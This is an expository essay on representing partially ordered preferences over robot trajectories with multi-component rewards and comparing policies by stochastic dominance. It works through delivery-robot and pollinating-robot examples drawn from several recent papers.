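*Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Manolo 2002), an earlier version of the paper under a pseudonym, sets out the conditions. The relation must be a preorder and satisfy independence, which means that if the judge ranks one policy above another, she must still do so when a coin toss replaces both with the same third policy half the time. The relation must also be continuous. If lotteries p and q change gradually towards limits, and p is at least as good as q at every stage, then p's limit must be at least as good as q's. Finally, the set of prizes must be compact, a technical condition that any finite set of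 trips meets. If the preferences are also complete, one function is enough, and the result is von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

### How many components does an order need?

The recipe gave the robot four components, but two are enough. We can find the smallest number by treating each component as a ranking of the trips. A linear extension is a total order that keeps every preference the judge stated and also ranks the pairs the judge left unranked. The robot's trips have exactly two linear extensions, T-F-S-W and T-S-F-W, from best to worst. They disagree only about F and S, so the preferences they share are exactly the judge's. One extension is not enough because it would rank F against S, so the smallest number is two. The order dimension of a partial order, which Ben Dushnik and Edwin Miller introduced in 1941, is the smallest number of linear extensions whose shared preferences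 are exactly those in the partial order.

Drago, Mussi and Metelli prove that the smallest number of components in a compatible utility equals the order dimension. Each extension gives one component, which scores a trip by the number of trips ranked below it. T then has (3, 3), F has (2, 1), S has (1, 2) and W has (0, 0). Conversely, sorting the trips by each component gives the extensions, but this requires a rule for ties. Candeal (2024), in *Finite multi-utility representable preferences and Pareto orderings*, breaks a tie on one component by looking at the next. T and F tie on speed, so safety decides between them, and sorting by speed gives T-F-S-W. Sorting by safety, with speed as the tie-breaker, gives T-S-F-W.

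An order based on three criteria can require a reward with three components. Suppose a judge values speed, safety and quiet, and each of six trips has a different combination of one or two of these qualities. She ranks one trip above another exactly when it has all the other's qualities and one more. She therefore ranks the trip that is only fast below the fast and safe trip and the fast and quiet trip, but does not rank it against the safe and quiet trip. To represent this, some component must put the fast trip above the safe and quiet one. A second component must put the safe trip above the fast and quiet one, and a third must put the quiet trip above the fast and safe one.

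No single component can score the fast trip above the safe and quiet trip and also score the safe trip above the fast and quiet trip. The safe and quiet trip scores at least as high as the safe trip, and the fast and quiet trip scores at least as high as the fast trip, so the fast trip would score above itself. The same argument applies if either comparison is paired with the third, which puts the quiet trip above the fast and safe trip. The order therefore needs three components.

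Candeal's six-item example has the same structure. The paper also gives a version with infinitely many pairs of options, in which each lower option is worse than every upper option except its own partner. By the same argument, every pair needs its own component, so no finite number of components is enough.

Drago, Mussi and Metelli show that constructing a compatible utility with the fewest components is NP-hard. Unless every problem in the class NP can be solved in polynomial time, no algorithm can always construct one in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of trajectories. In the workshop version of the paper, Drago and colleagues report that the difficulty starts at three linear extensions, since deciding whether three are enough is already NP-hard. The minimum is also hard to approximate. Under a similar assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a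 result within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the minimum for n trajectories, however small the positive number ε is. For a thousand trajectories and ε = 0.1, that factor is about 500.

These are worst cases. A designer who knows that the judge looks only at speed and safety, and can measure both, already has a compatible utility with two components. Drago and colleagues (2026), who study how to learn the components from noisy answers, also assume that the designer knows the number of objectives.

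### Building the components from chains

Drago, Mussi and Metelli offer a method for cases where nobody knows the criteria. It runs in polynomial time but may use more components than necessary. The method relies on chains, which are sets of trips that the person has ranked completely.

1. Cover all the trips with as few chains as possible. For the robot, T-F-W and S on its own will do.
2. Extend each chain to a total order by placing its members above every trip that the person has not ranked against them. The chain T-F-W puts F above S and gives T-F-S-W. The chain S puts S above F and gives T-S-F-W.
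3. Score each total order, for example by counting up from the bottom, and list the scores side by side.

The scores reproduce the partial order because two unranked trips cannot belong to the same chain. Each trip ranks above the other in the total order built from its own chain, so the total orders disagree about the pair.

The number of chains equals the width of the order, which is the size of the largest set of trips in which no two are ranked against each other. The order dimension is never larger than the width but can be smaller, as it is in the example with seven trajectories and three chains that Drago, Mussi and Metelli use to illustrate the method.

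| Chain | Total order, from worst to best |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 6 | 3, 7, 1, 4, 5, 2, 6 |
| 3, 7, 5 | 1, 2, 4, 3, 7, 5, 6 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 7, 4, 5, 6 |

The orders in the top two rows already disagree about every unranked pair, so the third component is unnecessary. The method can produce far more unnecessary components than this. If there are a thousand trips, each slightly faster and slightly less safe than the one before, the robot's judge ranks none of them against each other, so the method produces a thousand chains and a thousand components. Two would be enough, one for speed and one for safety. The trade-offs that remain after training may look much like those in this example.

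The running time grows at most with the cube of the number of trajectories, but that number can be enormous. With 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, there can be 40¹⁰ trajectories, or about ten million billion. In practice, a designer could apply the method only to a sample. Even a sample of 1,000 trajectories contains 499,500 pairs, and the judge would have to compare, without errors, every pair that transitivity does not settle.

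### The sizes of the numbers are arbitrary

An order doesn't measure how much better one trip is than another, so infinitely many utilities are compatible with it. Adding a constant to a component doesn't change the order, nor does stretching the component unevenly, as long as its scores stay in the same sequence. These changes don't matter when the robot compares trips, but they can change expected scores, which depend on the sizes of the scores.

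The table applies three compatible utilities to the choice at the depot between the main road (60% T, 30% F and 10% W) and the back lane (always S).

| | Speed and safety | Positions in the two extensions | Speed and safety, with a crash at −20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | (4, 4) | (3, 3) | (4, 4) |
| F | (4, 2) | (2, 1) | (4, 2) |
| S | (2, 4) | (1, 2) | (2, 4) |
| W | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (−20, −20) |
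| Main road, expected | (3.6, 3.0) | (2.4, 2.1) | (1.6, 1.0) |
| Back lane, expected | (2, 4) | (1, 2) | (2, 4) |
| Better policy | neither | main road | back lane |

All three columns reproduce the judge's order on the trips, but they lead to three different conclusions about the policies. The chain method's scores favour the main road only because step 3 counted up by one each time. This is why Drago, Mussi and Metelli define dominance between policies using all compatible utilities at once.

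A judge who could also compare lotteries would remove much of this freedom. For instance, knowing whether she would accept a 10% chance of a crash for a faster trip helps distinguish the first column from the third. Dubra and colleagues show that two sets of utilities represent the same preferences over lotteries only if the functions in each set can be built from those in the other by adding constants, multiplying by nonnegative numbers, summing and taking limits. None of these operations can lower a crash's score without changing the other trips' scores.

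### From scores for trips to rewards for steps

Standard reinforcement learning algorithms need each step to have a reward that depends only on the step's number, the current state and the action. A trip's score is the sum of these rewards. A compatible utility scores the trip as a whole, so it can also depend on combinations of steps.

Suppose the robot delivers two parcels to a customer, one after the other, and leaves each at the front or the back door. It returns to the depot in between, and its state does not record which door it used. The customer wants both parcels in the same place, and the judge ranks the possible runs front-front, back-back, front-back and back-front, from best to worst. No rewards for single steps can reproduce this ranking. Each matching run would have to score higher than each mixed run, so the two matching runs would need a higher combined reward than the two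 mixed runs. But both pairs contain the same four steps, so their combined rewards are equal.

Drago, Mussi and Metelli therefore look for the closest approximation. They choose the utility u and the step rewards r together so as to minimise

Σ_j Σ_τ ( u_j(τ) − Σ_h r_{h,j}(s_h, a_h) )²

where j runs over the components, τ over the trajectories and h over the steps, and s_h and a_h are the state and action at step h. Each component has its own linear extension. The best trajectory in it must score 1, the worst must score 0, and each must score at least a small amount ε above the next one down. This is a quadratic programme, a problem with a squared objective and linear constraints, and standard software solves it efficiently. The programme turns the arbitrary sizes to advantage, since it can pick whichever scores come closest to a sum of step rewards. But it picks them because they fit, and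 the gaps between them say nothing about how much the judge cares. If the minimum, η*, is zero, the step rewards reproduce the order exactly.

The published formula for the best rewards inverts a matrix that has no inverse when trajectories have two or more steps. This is because adding a point to every reward at one step and subtracting a point from every reward at another leaves each trajectory's total unchanged. A least-squares solver that can handle a matrix with no inverse gives the same fit.

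For the parcels, with one component and ε = 0.1, η* is 0.3025. One of the best solutions is as follows.

| Run | Utility | Sum of step rewards |
|---|---|---|
| front-front | 1 | 0.725 |
| back-back | 0.55 | 0.275 |
| front-back | 0.45 | 0.725 |
| back-front | 0 | 0.275 |

These rewards are higher when the first parcel goes to the front door, and they don't depend on where the second one goes. A robot that maximises them may choose front-back and get a utility of 0.45 instead of 1.

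Drago, Mussi and Metelli prove that the loss from the approximation is at most 2√(mη*), where m is the number of components. For the parcels, this bound is 1.1, which is no help because the scale only runs from 0 to 1. The bound also gets looser as the number of trajectories grows, because η* is the sum of their squared errors. With one component, an error of 0.01 on each of 10,000 trajectories gives a bound of 2. The proof contains a tighter bound, which for one component is twice the largest error on any trajectory. This gives 0.02 in the same example and 0.55 for the parcels, which is exactly the most the robot can lose.

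When the reward has several components, the theorem compares two Pareto fronts, the set of policies undominated under the original utility and the set undominated under the step rewards. It compares each policy on one front with the closest policy on the other, using the sum of the shortfalls on the components where the closest policy does worse. A small bound therefore guarantees that a good substitute exists, though the robot may choose a different policy. When a designer can see what the rewards are missing, it is better to change the state to include it. If the robot's state recorded where it left the first parcel, step rewards could reproduce the judge's ranking exactly, but the robot would have more states to learn about.

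### Are the components the person's objectives?

Many different sets of goals produce the same order, so the components need not be the judge's goals. For example, a second judge, unlike the first, trades speed against safety, but she has no exact rate of exchange. She accepts any weight on speed from 0.4 to 0.6, with the rest on safety, and ranks one trip above another only if it scores higher at all of these weights. Checking the two extreme weights is enough, so her components are 0.6 × speed + 0.4 × safety and 0.4 × speed + 0.6 × safety. F has (3.2, 2.8) and S has (2.8, 3.2), so she cannot rank them either, and her order on the robot's four trips is the same as the first judge's.

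The two judges differ over the improved trips. For the second judge, S+ scores (3.1, 3.4) and does not beat F, but S++ scores (3.4, 3.6) and does. A reward with several components can therefore represent someone who makes trade-offs within limits, as well as someone who refuses all trade-offs. But each of the second judge's components is a blend of speed and safety, at the limit of what she would accept.

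If a judge left F and S unranked only because they lacked information, the order would be the same and would still need two components. A designer who fits two components and labels them "speed" and "safety" has to check those labels against something other than the order, such as the trips' measured speeds or the judge's explanations.

Even when the labels are right, the robot should not maximise only one component. T and F tie on speed, so a robot that maximises speed alone may choose F, although the judge ranks T above it. Alcantud and colleagues point out that maximising one function from such a set can lead to a dominated option. The chosen option is always undominated if every function gives a higher score to whichever option the person prefers, as the positions in the two linear extensions do. Evren (2012) notes in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*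 that the theorem for lotteries typically gives some functions without this property.

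## When outcomes are only partly ordered, when is one policy better than another?

A reward with several components can reproduce the judge's ranking of trips, but the sizes of its numbers are arbitrary and affect policies' expected scores. An alternative is to compare policies only by how likely they are to produce good trips. When the judge has ranked every trip, this comparison is called first-order stochastic dominance and has one standard definition. If some trips are unranked, there are several definitions, and they can differ on which of two policies is better.

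### When every trip has a rank

Suppose for now that the judge prefers F to S, so her ranking from best to worst is T, F, S, W. For each trip, we calculate the probability that a policy produces that trip or a better one. One policy dominates another if this probability is at least as high for every trip and higher for at least one.

| Policy | T | F or better | S or better | W or better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
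| Main road (60% T, 30% F, 10% W) | 60% | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| Main road, driven carefully (70% T, 25% F, 5% W) | 70% | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| Back lane (always S) | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

On the main road, careful driving dominates ordinary driving, even if the judge does not say how bad a crash is. Neither way of driving on the main road dominates the back lane or is dominated by it, because the main road is more likely to produce T but the back lane never produces a crash.

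### Increasing sets

If the judge takes back her decision about F and S, "F or better" means T or F, and "S or better" means T or S. Both are increasing sets, meaning that whenever the set contains a trip, it also contains every trip at least as good. The set {F} is not increasing, because it leaves out T, which is better than F. Apart from the empty set and the set of all trips, which have the same probability under every policy, the increasing sets are {T}, {T, F}, {T, S} and {T, F, S}.

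Fürnkranz and colleagues use such sets to compare policies, following a 1987 paper by William Massey on random processes with partly ordered states. The designer chooses a family of increasing sets. One policy is at least as good as another if, for every set in the family, it is at least as likely to produce an outcome in that set. It dominates the other if it is also more likely to do so for some set. Fürnkranz and colleagues suggest that a reasonable family has one set for each trip, containing that trip and every trip at least as good.

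They illustrate the definition with two distributions over four outcomes. If we assign their numbers to the robot's trips, one policy produces T in 50% of runs, F in 20%, S in 20% and W in 10%. The other produces T in 10%, F in 40%, S in 10% and W in 40%. The first policy dominates because it has the higher probability of T (50% against 10%), of F or better (70% against 50%) and of S or better (70% against 20%).

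Fürnkranz and colleagues want the resulting relation between policies to be transitive, and they cite two conditions from Massey under which it is. The family must be strongly separating, meaning that whenever trip A is not at least as good as trip B, some set in the family contains B but not A. The family must also be a determining class, meaning that a policy's probabilities for the sets in it determine the policy's whole distribution over trips.

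Transitivity needs neither of Massey's conditions. Whatever the sets are, if one policy gives each set at least as high a probability as a second policy does, and the second gives each set at least as high a probability as a third, then the first also gives each set at least as high a probability as the third. *Some Theory of Stochastic Dominance* (Mosler and Scarsini, 1991) states the general result that any family of sets gives a preorder, and a rich enough family gives a partial order. Separation instead ensures that a policy that always produces trip A is at least as good as one that always produces trip B only if the judge ranks A at least as high as B. The determining condition ensures that two policies are equally good only if they give every trip the same probability.

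Because some policies remain incomparable, there may be no single best one. Fürnkranz and colleagues call a policy optimal if no other policy dominates it, and an action optimal in a state if at least one optimal policy takes it there. By this definition, both roads out of the depot are optimal, and so is tossing a coin to choose between them. To grade the remaining policies, they remove the optimal ones, call the undominated policies among the rest second-best, and repeat. Their learning algorithm ranks actions by comparing simulated runs and does not calculate which policies dominate others.

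### How the choice of sets can reverse the result

The family that Fürnkranz and colleagues suggest leaves out {T, F, S}, one of the robot's increasing sets. This set contains every trip except a crash, but it is not the set of all trips at least as good as one particular trip. To see the effect of leaving it out, suppose policy G produces T (the best trip) or W (a crash) with equal probability, while policy M produces F or S (both middling trips) with equal probability. The example is not theirs, but the calculation only applies their definition.

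G has a 50% chance of T, and M has none. Each policy has a 50% chance of F or better and a 50% chance of S or better. G therefore dominates M, even though G crashes in half of its runs and M never crashes.

In *Preference-Based Planning in Stochastic Environments* (2024), Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu take three families of sets from Massey and call the resulting orders weak, weak* and strong.

- The weak order uses the family that Fürnkranz and colleagues suggest. For each trip x, it compares the chance of getting x or something at least as good.
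- The weak* order has one set for each trip x, containing everything except x and the trips that x is at least as good as. A higher probability for this set means a lower chance of getting x or something no better.
- The strong order uses every increasing set.

The weak and weak* orders differ in how they treat unranked trips. When x is F, the weak order counts S as a failure because S is not at least as good as F, while the weak* order counts S as a success because S is not worse than F. If the judge has ranked every trip, all three orders are the same.

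| Set of trips | G | M | Weak | Weak* | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {T} | 50% | 0% | tested | – | tested |
| {T, F} | 50% | 50% | tested | tested | tested |
| {T, S} | 50% | 50% | tested | tested | tested |
| {T, F, S} | 50% | 100% | – | tested | tested |
| **Better policy** | | | **G** | **M** | **neither** |

An example from Rahmani and colleagues' paper shows the same reversal. In the robot's terms, one policy produces F in 50% of runs, S in 30% and W in 20%, and another produces T in 30%, F in 20% and W in 50%. The second policy, which has a 50% chance of a crash, is better in the weak order, worse in the weak* order, and incomparable to the first in the strong order.

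M has higher average speed and safety scores than G, with 3 on both compared with G's 2 on both. As with the choice at the depot, this result depends on the sizes of the scores. If T scored 10 on both, G would average 5 on both and beat M.

### The assumption behind each weak order

An example with two deliveries shows how the weak orders differ. A customer orders a pair of shoes, and each shoe comes in its own box. She most wants both boxes to arrive, least wants neither to arrive, and does not rank getting only the left shoe against getting only the right. Because a single shoe is almost useless, a policy that delivers both boxes or neither suits her better than one that always delivers exactly one.

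A patient orders the same medicine from two manufacturers but needs only one packet. Again, receiving both packets is the best outcome, receiving neither is the worst, and he does not rank one manufacturer's packet against the other's. He wants the policy that always delivers exactly one packet.

The customer's and the patient's rankings of outcomes have the same structure as the order on the robot's trips. The weak order gives the right answer for the shoes and the wrong one for the medicine, while the weak* order does the reverse. Using the weak order on four outcomes like these means assuming that the best and worst together are worth at least as much as the middle two. The weak* order requires the opposite assumption. Neither the customer's ranking nor the patient's includes either assumption.

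Mosler and Scarsini describe the patient's attitude as bivariate risk aversion. They compare two lotteries over amounts of two goods. The first gives an increase in both goods or in neither, with equal probability, and the second gives an increase in exactly one of them, chosen at random. Someone who is risk-averse in this sense prefers the second lottery, because the first might give neither increase. This preference is independent of ordinary risk aversion about a single good, since the two lotteries give the same even chance of an increase in each good.

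Another drawback of the weak orders is that two policies they rank can become incomparable when the judge provides more information. In the weak order, G is better than M as long as the judge has not ranked F against S. If she then ranks F above S, {T, F, S} becomes the set of everything at least as good as S, so the weak order must also compare the policies on that set. M is more likely than G to produce an outcome in it, so the two policies become incomparable. The same happens if she ranks S above F. A designer who used the weak order would therefore prefer G only until the judge ranked F and S, whichever way she ranked them.

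In the strong order, a policy that is at least as good as another stays at least as good when the judge adds a new ranking between outcomes. The new ranking can only remove increasing sets, so the policy is still at least as good on all that remain. Any increasing set can also form the top of some linear extension, which is a complete ranking consistent with the judge's order. Therefore, one policy is at least as good as another in the strong order exactly when it is at least as good in every linear extension.

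### Pairing the runs

Kamae, Krengel and O'Brien (1977) used a theorem by Strassen to show that one distribution is at least as good as another in the strong order exactly when we can pair their outcomes so that the first distribution's outcome is always at least as good as the second's. They assumed a partial order, but Lindvall points out in *On Strassen's Theorem on Stochastic Domination* that a preorder is enough, so different outcomes may be equally good.

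This pairing works for the two policies with Fürnkranz and colleagues' numbers. In ten typical runs, the better policy produces five T, two F, two S and one W, while the other produces one T, four F, one S and four W.

| Better policy | Other policy | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| T | T | 1 |
| T | F | 2 |
| T | W | 2 |
| F | F | 2 |
| S | S | 1 |
| S | W | 1 |
| W | W | 1 |

No such pairing exists for G and M in either direction. Half of G's runs are crashes and the other half are T, but M has no trip as bad as a crash or as good as T.

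The strong order can involve a very large number of sets. If the judge has ranked none of ten trips against each other, every subset is increasing, which gives 1,022 sets, excluding the empty set and the full one. Each weak order needs only ten. Comparing two given policies doesn't require checking every set, because one can search for a pairing instead. That search is a linear programme, a standard optimisation problem, with at most one unknown for each combination of a trip from one policy and a trip from the other. The number of sets is more of a problem when a planner searches for undominated policies and treats each set as a separate objective.

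Rahmani and colleagues note that the strong order is known to be conservative and present the weak orders as less so. The strong order does leave more policies undominated, because a policy must pass more tests to dominate another. But the weak orders settle the choice between G and M only by adding an assumption about how the outcomes combine. A designer who knows that the assumption holds, as with the shoes, can reasonably use the corresponding weak order. Otherwise the strong order is safer, since it relies only on the judge's ranking.

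### A planner for partly ordered goals

Rahmani and colleagues built a planner that can use any of the three orders. The designer supplies a ranked list of goals and the probabilities with which the surroundings change, and the planner calculates a policy from these rather than learning from experience.

Their example is a robot bee that pollinates the garden of a man called Bob. He grows tulips, daisies and orchids, and because tulips have the shortest lives, he distinguishes four outcomes:

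- **p₁**: the robot pollinates the tulips first and then at least one other type of flower;
- **p₂**: it pollinates two types, starting with daisies or orchids;
- **p₃**: it pollinates only the tulips;
- **p₄**: it pollinates only daisies, only orchids or nothing.

Bob ranks p₁ highest and p₄ lowest, and does not rank p₂ against p₃. This order has the same structure as the order on the delivery robot's trips, with p₁ corresponding to T, p₂ and p₃ to F and S, and p₄ to W.

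The designer begins by writing each goal in linear temporal logic on finite traces, a formal language for statements about what happens during a run that ends. It has the usual "not", "and" and "or", together with operators for "next", "until", "eventually" and "always". With t, d and o for the pollination of tulips, daisies and orchids, p₃ becomes

(¬d ∧ ¬o) U (t ∧ □(¬d ∧ ¬o))

where ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", U means "until" and □ means "always from now on". In words, the robot pollinates no daisies or orchids until it pollinates the tulips, and none from then on.

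A run may meet several goals at once, so the planner compares runs by the best goals they meet. If Bob preferred visiting place A to visiting place B, a run that visited both would be exactly as good as one that visited only A. When a run has several best goals that are unranked against each other, one run is at least as good as another if each of the first run's best goals is at least as good as some best goal of the second.

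Under this rule, a run that achieves less can count as strictly better than one that achieves more. Suppose A and B are unranked. The best goal of a run that visits only A is A, which is as good as the A in a run that visits both. But the run that visits both also has B among its best goals, and B is not at least as good as A, so the run that visits only A counts as strictly better. The designer can prevent this by adding "visit both" as a separate goal and ranking it above the other two. The problem does not arise in the garden, because no run can meet more than one of Bob's four goals.

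Next, the planner turns the goals into what Rahmani and colleagues call a preference automaton. For each goal, it builds a finite automaton, a simple machine that follows the run step by step and stores only enough information to determine whether the run so far meets the goal. It then combines these machines into one whose state records the state of each.

The preference automaton sorts its states into groups, with arrows from worse groups to better ones, instead of marking some states as accepting like an ordinary automaton. Two runs that end in the same group are equally good. If the arrows lead from one run's group to the other's, the other run is better. If they lead in neither direction, the runs are incomparable. The garden's automaton has six states in four groups, with one group for each of Bob's outcomes.

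The designer still has to state the goals and rank them. A follow-up, *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), studies how to learn such preferences from a person's comparisons.

The planner then combines the preference automaton with the Markov decision process that describes the garden. Each combined state pairs a state of the garden with a state of the automaton. The robot's actions and the probabilities of what happens next stay the same, and the automaton's state changes according to what the robot has just done. The automaton's state supplies the memory that the robot lacked in the example of the two parcels, so how good a run is now depends only on the combined state in which it ends.

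Finally, for each set in the chosen order, the planner creates an objective to maximise the probability that the run ends in that set. For the garden, the weak order gives three objectives: the probability of p₁, of p₁ or p₂, and of p₁ or p₃. The weak* order replaces the first with the probability of p₁, p₂ or p₃, and the strong order uses all four.

Rahmani and colleagues prove that any policy on the Pareto front of this multi-objective problem is undominated in the corresponding order on policies. Designers can therefore use existing software for multi-objective problems. Calculating the whole front is generally infeasible, so in practice they compute or approximate part of it.

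### What happened in the garden

The robot's battery lasts for 12 steps. A bird flies about in the south-east of the garden, and the robot has to stop and hide whenever the bird is in the same cell. It also cannot pollinate in the rain, which starts and stops at random. The robot always moves in the chosen direction in one version of the experiment, but in the other it does so only 70% of the time and otherwise slips sideways.

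For the reliable robot, the garden had 10,460 states and 280,643 possible transitions, and the combined process had 36,649 states and 946,467 transitions. For the unreliable robot, the number of transitions rose from 779,396 to 2,628,508. Constructing both processes took about five seconds in each version.

To find policies on the Pareto front, Rahmani and colleagues gave each objective a weight and maximised the weighted sum. They drew 1,000 random sets of weights for each order, and no policy in the resulting samples dominated another. A dominating policy would have a higher weighted sum whenever all the weights were positive, so this result was expected and is more a check on the software than a test of the theory.

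The weights give each outcome a score equal to the sum of the weights of all the sets that contain it. In the weak order, p₁ belongs to all three sets, so it scores 1 if the weights add up to 1. The score of p₂ is the weight on "p₁ or p₂", the score of p₃ is the weight on "p₁ or p₃", and p₄ scores 0. The table shows four of the policies the planner found for the reliable robot.

| Score of p₂ | Score of p₃ | Chance of p₁ | Chance of p₂ | Chance of p₃ | Chance of p₄ |
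|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.541 | 0.318 | 6.8% | 80.6% | 11.9% | 0.7% |
| 0.438 | 0.199 | 14.6% | 58.0% | 24.9% | 2.5% |
| 0.208 | 0.050 | 24.0% | 19.2% | 54.7% | 2.1% |
| 0.223 | 0.349 | 23.9% | 1.1% | 74.1% | 0.9% |

No policy in the table dominates another in the weak order, even though the chance of p₂ ranges from about 1% to 81%. A planner that returns undominated policies can therefore leave much for Bob to decide.

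The chance of p₁ never reaches 25%, however much weight it gets, because the robot needs at least 12 steps to achieve it and any delay makes it fail. In the third row, p₃ is the most likely outcome, although it scores less than p₂, because a robot that aims for p₁ pollinates the tulips first and achieves p₃ if it then runs out of time.

The choice of order also limits the scores that Bob's outcomes can have, whatever the weights. In the weak order, the scores of p₂ and p₃ never add up to more than 1, so no choice of weights can give both a score close to p₁'s. In the weak* order, they always add up to at least 1. The strong order allows sums above and below 1. With equal weights, p₂ and p₃ each score 1/3 in the weak order, 1/2 in the strong order and 2/3 in the weak* order.

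This did not change the policy reported for the reliable robot with equal weights. For the unreliable robot, the chance of p₁ was small in all three orders and fell as the scores of the middle outcomes rose.

| Robot and order | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable, all three orders | 24.1% | 5.3% | 69.9% | 0.7% |
| Unreliable, weak | 0.8% | 82.1% | 12.0% | 5.1% |
| Unreliable, strong | 0.2% | 93.1% | 2.6% | 4.1% |
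| Unreliable, weak* | 0.0% | 95.3% | 0.7% | 4.0% |

The evidence comes from one simulated garden with four outcomes, and the weights were not Bob's. A later version, *Preference-based probabilistic planning with partially-ordered temporal goals* (Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu, *Automatica*, 2026), reports two case studies of robots.

Switching from the reliable robot to the unreliable one had a much larger effect than the choice of order. The reliable robot usually pollinated only the tulips, while the unreliable one usually pollinated two types of flower and left the tulips for later or skipped them. Bob had not ranked these outcomes, and equal weights gave them the same score, so the planner chose between them by how likely the robot was to succeed and whether it still had a chance of p₁. This is sensible if Bob regards p₂ and p₃ as equally good. If he finds them incomparable, the robot's reliability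 determined a choice that his preferences left open.

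## Why can policies stay incomparable even when every outcome is ranked?

Suppose Bob ranked p₂ above p₃. All four outcomes in his garden would then be ranked in a single order, but none of the four policies that the planner found for the reliable robot would dominate another. One of them achieves p₁ in 24.0% of runs and p₂ or better in 43.2%. Another achieves p₁ in only 6.8% of runs but p₂ or better in 87.4%. Which is better depends on how much Bob prefers p₁ to p₂, which his ranking doesn't show. Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Comparisons*, count this among the main difficulties of learning from pairwise comparisons, which show which of two trajectories is preferred but not how strongly.

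### One ranking, two verdicts

Drago and colleagues illustrate the problem using three trajectories. In the delivery robot example, the judge ranks T above F and F above W, a crash. Policy A produces T and F equally often. Policy B produces T in 80% of runs and W in the other 20%. The table compares the two policies under two utilities.

| Score of T | Score of F | Score of W | Expected score of A | Expected score of B | Better policy |
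|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3.2 | B |
| 4 | 2 | −2 | 3 | 2.8 | A |

Both utilities reproduce the judge's ranking, and they differ only in the score of a crash. The policies break even when that score is −1. The ranking requires only that it be lower than 2, so it is compatible with either verdict. (The paper prints the ranking in this example upside down, but its scores make clear which trajectory is best.)

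A standard reward model would still rank one policy above the other, because it has to assign a size to every gap between scores, which it infers from how consistently the judge answers. Suppose she picks T over F in 90% of questions about that pair, and F over W in 99%. The Bradley-Terry model then fits a gap of 2.2 between T and F and 4.6 between F and W, which makes A better. If she picks F over W in only 95% of questions, the second gap shrinks to 2.9 and B becomes better. The robot would then accept a crash in one run out of five because the judge pressed the wrong key slightly more often. How reliably she tells two trips apart doesn't necessarily show how much risk she would take to get the better one.

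### Dominance under every compatible utility

Drago and colleagues avoid choosing among the utilities by using all of them. Write d_π(τ) for the probability that policy π produces trajectory τ, and

J(π; u) = Σ_τ d_π(τ) u(τ)

for its expected score under utility u. When the judge has ranked every trip, π dominates π′ if J(π; u) is greater than J(π′; u) for every compatible u with a single component. If it is never smaller, π is at least as good as π′. By this definition, A and B are incomparable.

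The other example has four trajectories. Suppose the judge ranks F above S, so that her order from best to worst is T, F, S, W. Policy C produces these trajectories, in that order, with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 10% and 20%, and policy D with probabilities of 30%, 20%, 40% and 10%.

| Scores of T, F, S and W | Expected score of C | Expected score of D | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 2.9 | 2.7 | C |
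| 10, 9, 8, 1 | 7.7 | 8.1 | D |

C produces more of the two best trips but also more crashes. If the first three trips have nearly the same score and a crash scores far lower, avoiding the crash matters most. Neither policy dominates, so a total order on trips gives only a partial preorder on policies.

There are infinitely many compatible utilities, so they can't be checked one by one. Drago and colleagues prove that it is enough to check for first-order stochastic dominance, which means adding up each policy's probabilities from the best trip downwards and comparing the running totals.

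| | T | F or better | S or better | W or better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy C | 40% | 70% | 80% | 100% |
| Policy D | 30% | 50% | 90% | 100% |
| C's lead | +10 | +20 | −10 | 0 |

C is ahead on the first two totals and behind on the third, so neither policy passes. To see why the test covers every compatible utility, number the N trips from best to worst and let L(n) be π's lead over π′ in the probability of producing one of the n best. Rearranging the sum of scores gives

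J(π; u) − J(π′; u) = Σ (u(n) − u(n+1)) L(n), for n from 1 to N − 1.

The ranking makes every gap u(n) − u(n+1) positive but does not fix its size. With the scores 4, 3, 2, 1, each gap is 1, and C's advantage is 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.2. With the scores 10, 9, 8, 1, the last gap is 7, and C's advantage is 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.7 = −0.4. The advantage can become negative only if at least one lead is negative, and then a large enough gap at that point will make it so.

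The published proof uses a utility that gives the n best trips one score and all the others zero. This utility is not compatible, because it ties trips that the judge has ranked, but spreading the scores slightly apart fixes the proof. The test takes one pass through the list, so its running time is proportional to the number of trajectories.

### The test for a partial order

When some trips are unranked, a compatible utility needs several components. One policy dominates another if, under every compatible utility, its expected score is at least as high on every component and higher on at least one. Drago and colleagues reduce this to the case where every trip is ranked, which they have already solved. A policy is at least as good as another exactly when it passes the running-total test in every linear extension of the judge's order, and it then dominates unless the two policies give every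 trip the same probability.

The robot's order has only two linear extensions, so checking both is easy, but other orders can have far more. If the judge has ranked none of ten trips against each other, there are 3,628,800 extensions. Drago and colleagues report that they have no polynomial-time algorithm for the test and, in the version published in the proceedings of the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, conjecture that the problem is computationally hard.

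If we measure the problem's size by the number of trajectories, as the paper does for its other algorithms, the conjecture is false. The argument below combines the paper's theorem with well-known results, but it is not in the paper.

1. Passing the test in every linear extension is the same as being at least as good in the strong order. The question is therefore whether π is at least as likely as π′ to produce a trip in each increasing set.
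2. To answer that question, it is enough to find the increasing set U with the smallest value of Σ (d_π(τ) − d_π′(τ)), where τ runs over the trips in U. If the smallest value is zero, π is at least as good. If it is negative, π fails.
3. Finding that set is a maximum-closure problem. In such a problem, each item has a weight, arrows connect some of the items, and the aim is to find the heaviest set that no arrow leaves. Here the weight of a trip is d_π′(τ) − d_π(τ), and an arrow leads from each trip to every trip at least as good.
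4. Jean-Claude Picard showed in 1976 that maximum-closure problems reduce to finding a minimum cut, the cheapest way to separate two points in a network. Polynomial-time algorithms for minimum cuts have existed for decades.

Suppose the judge withdraws her ranking of F against S. Compared with policy D, policy C has 10 percentage points more of T, 10 more of F and 10 more of W, but 30 fewer of S. For C to be at least as good as D, its surplus probability on trips at least as good as S must cover the 30 missing points. Only T qualifies, because F is unranked against S and W is worse, so 20 points remain uncovered. D has the same 20-point lead on the increasing set {T, S}, where it produces a trip 70% of the time and C 50%. By the max-flow min-cut theorem, the uncovered amount always equals the other policy's largest lead on any increasing set.

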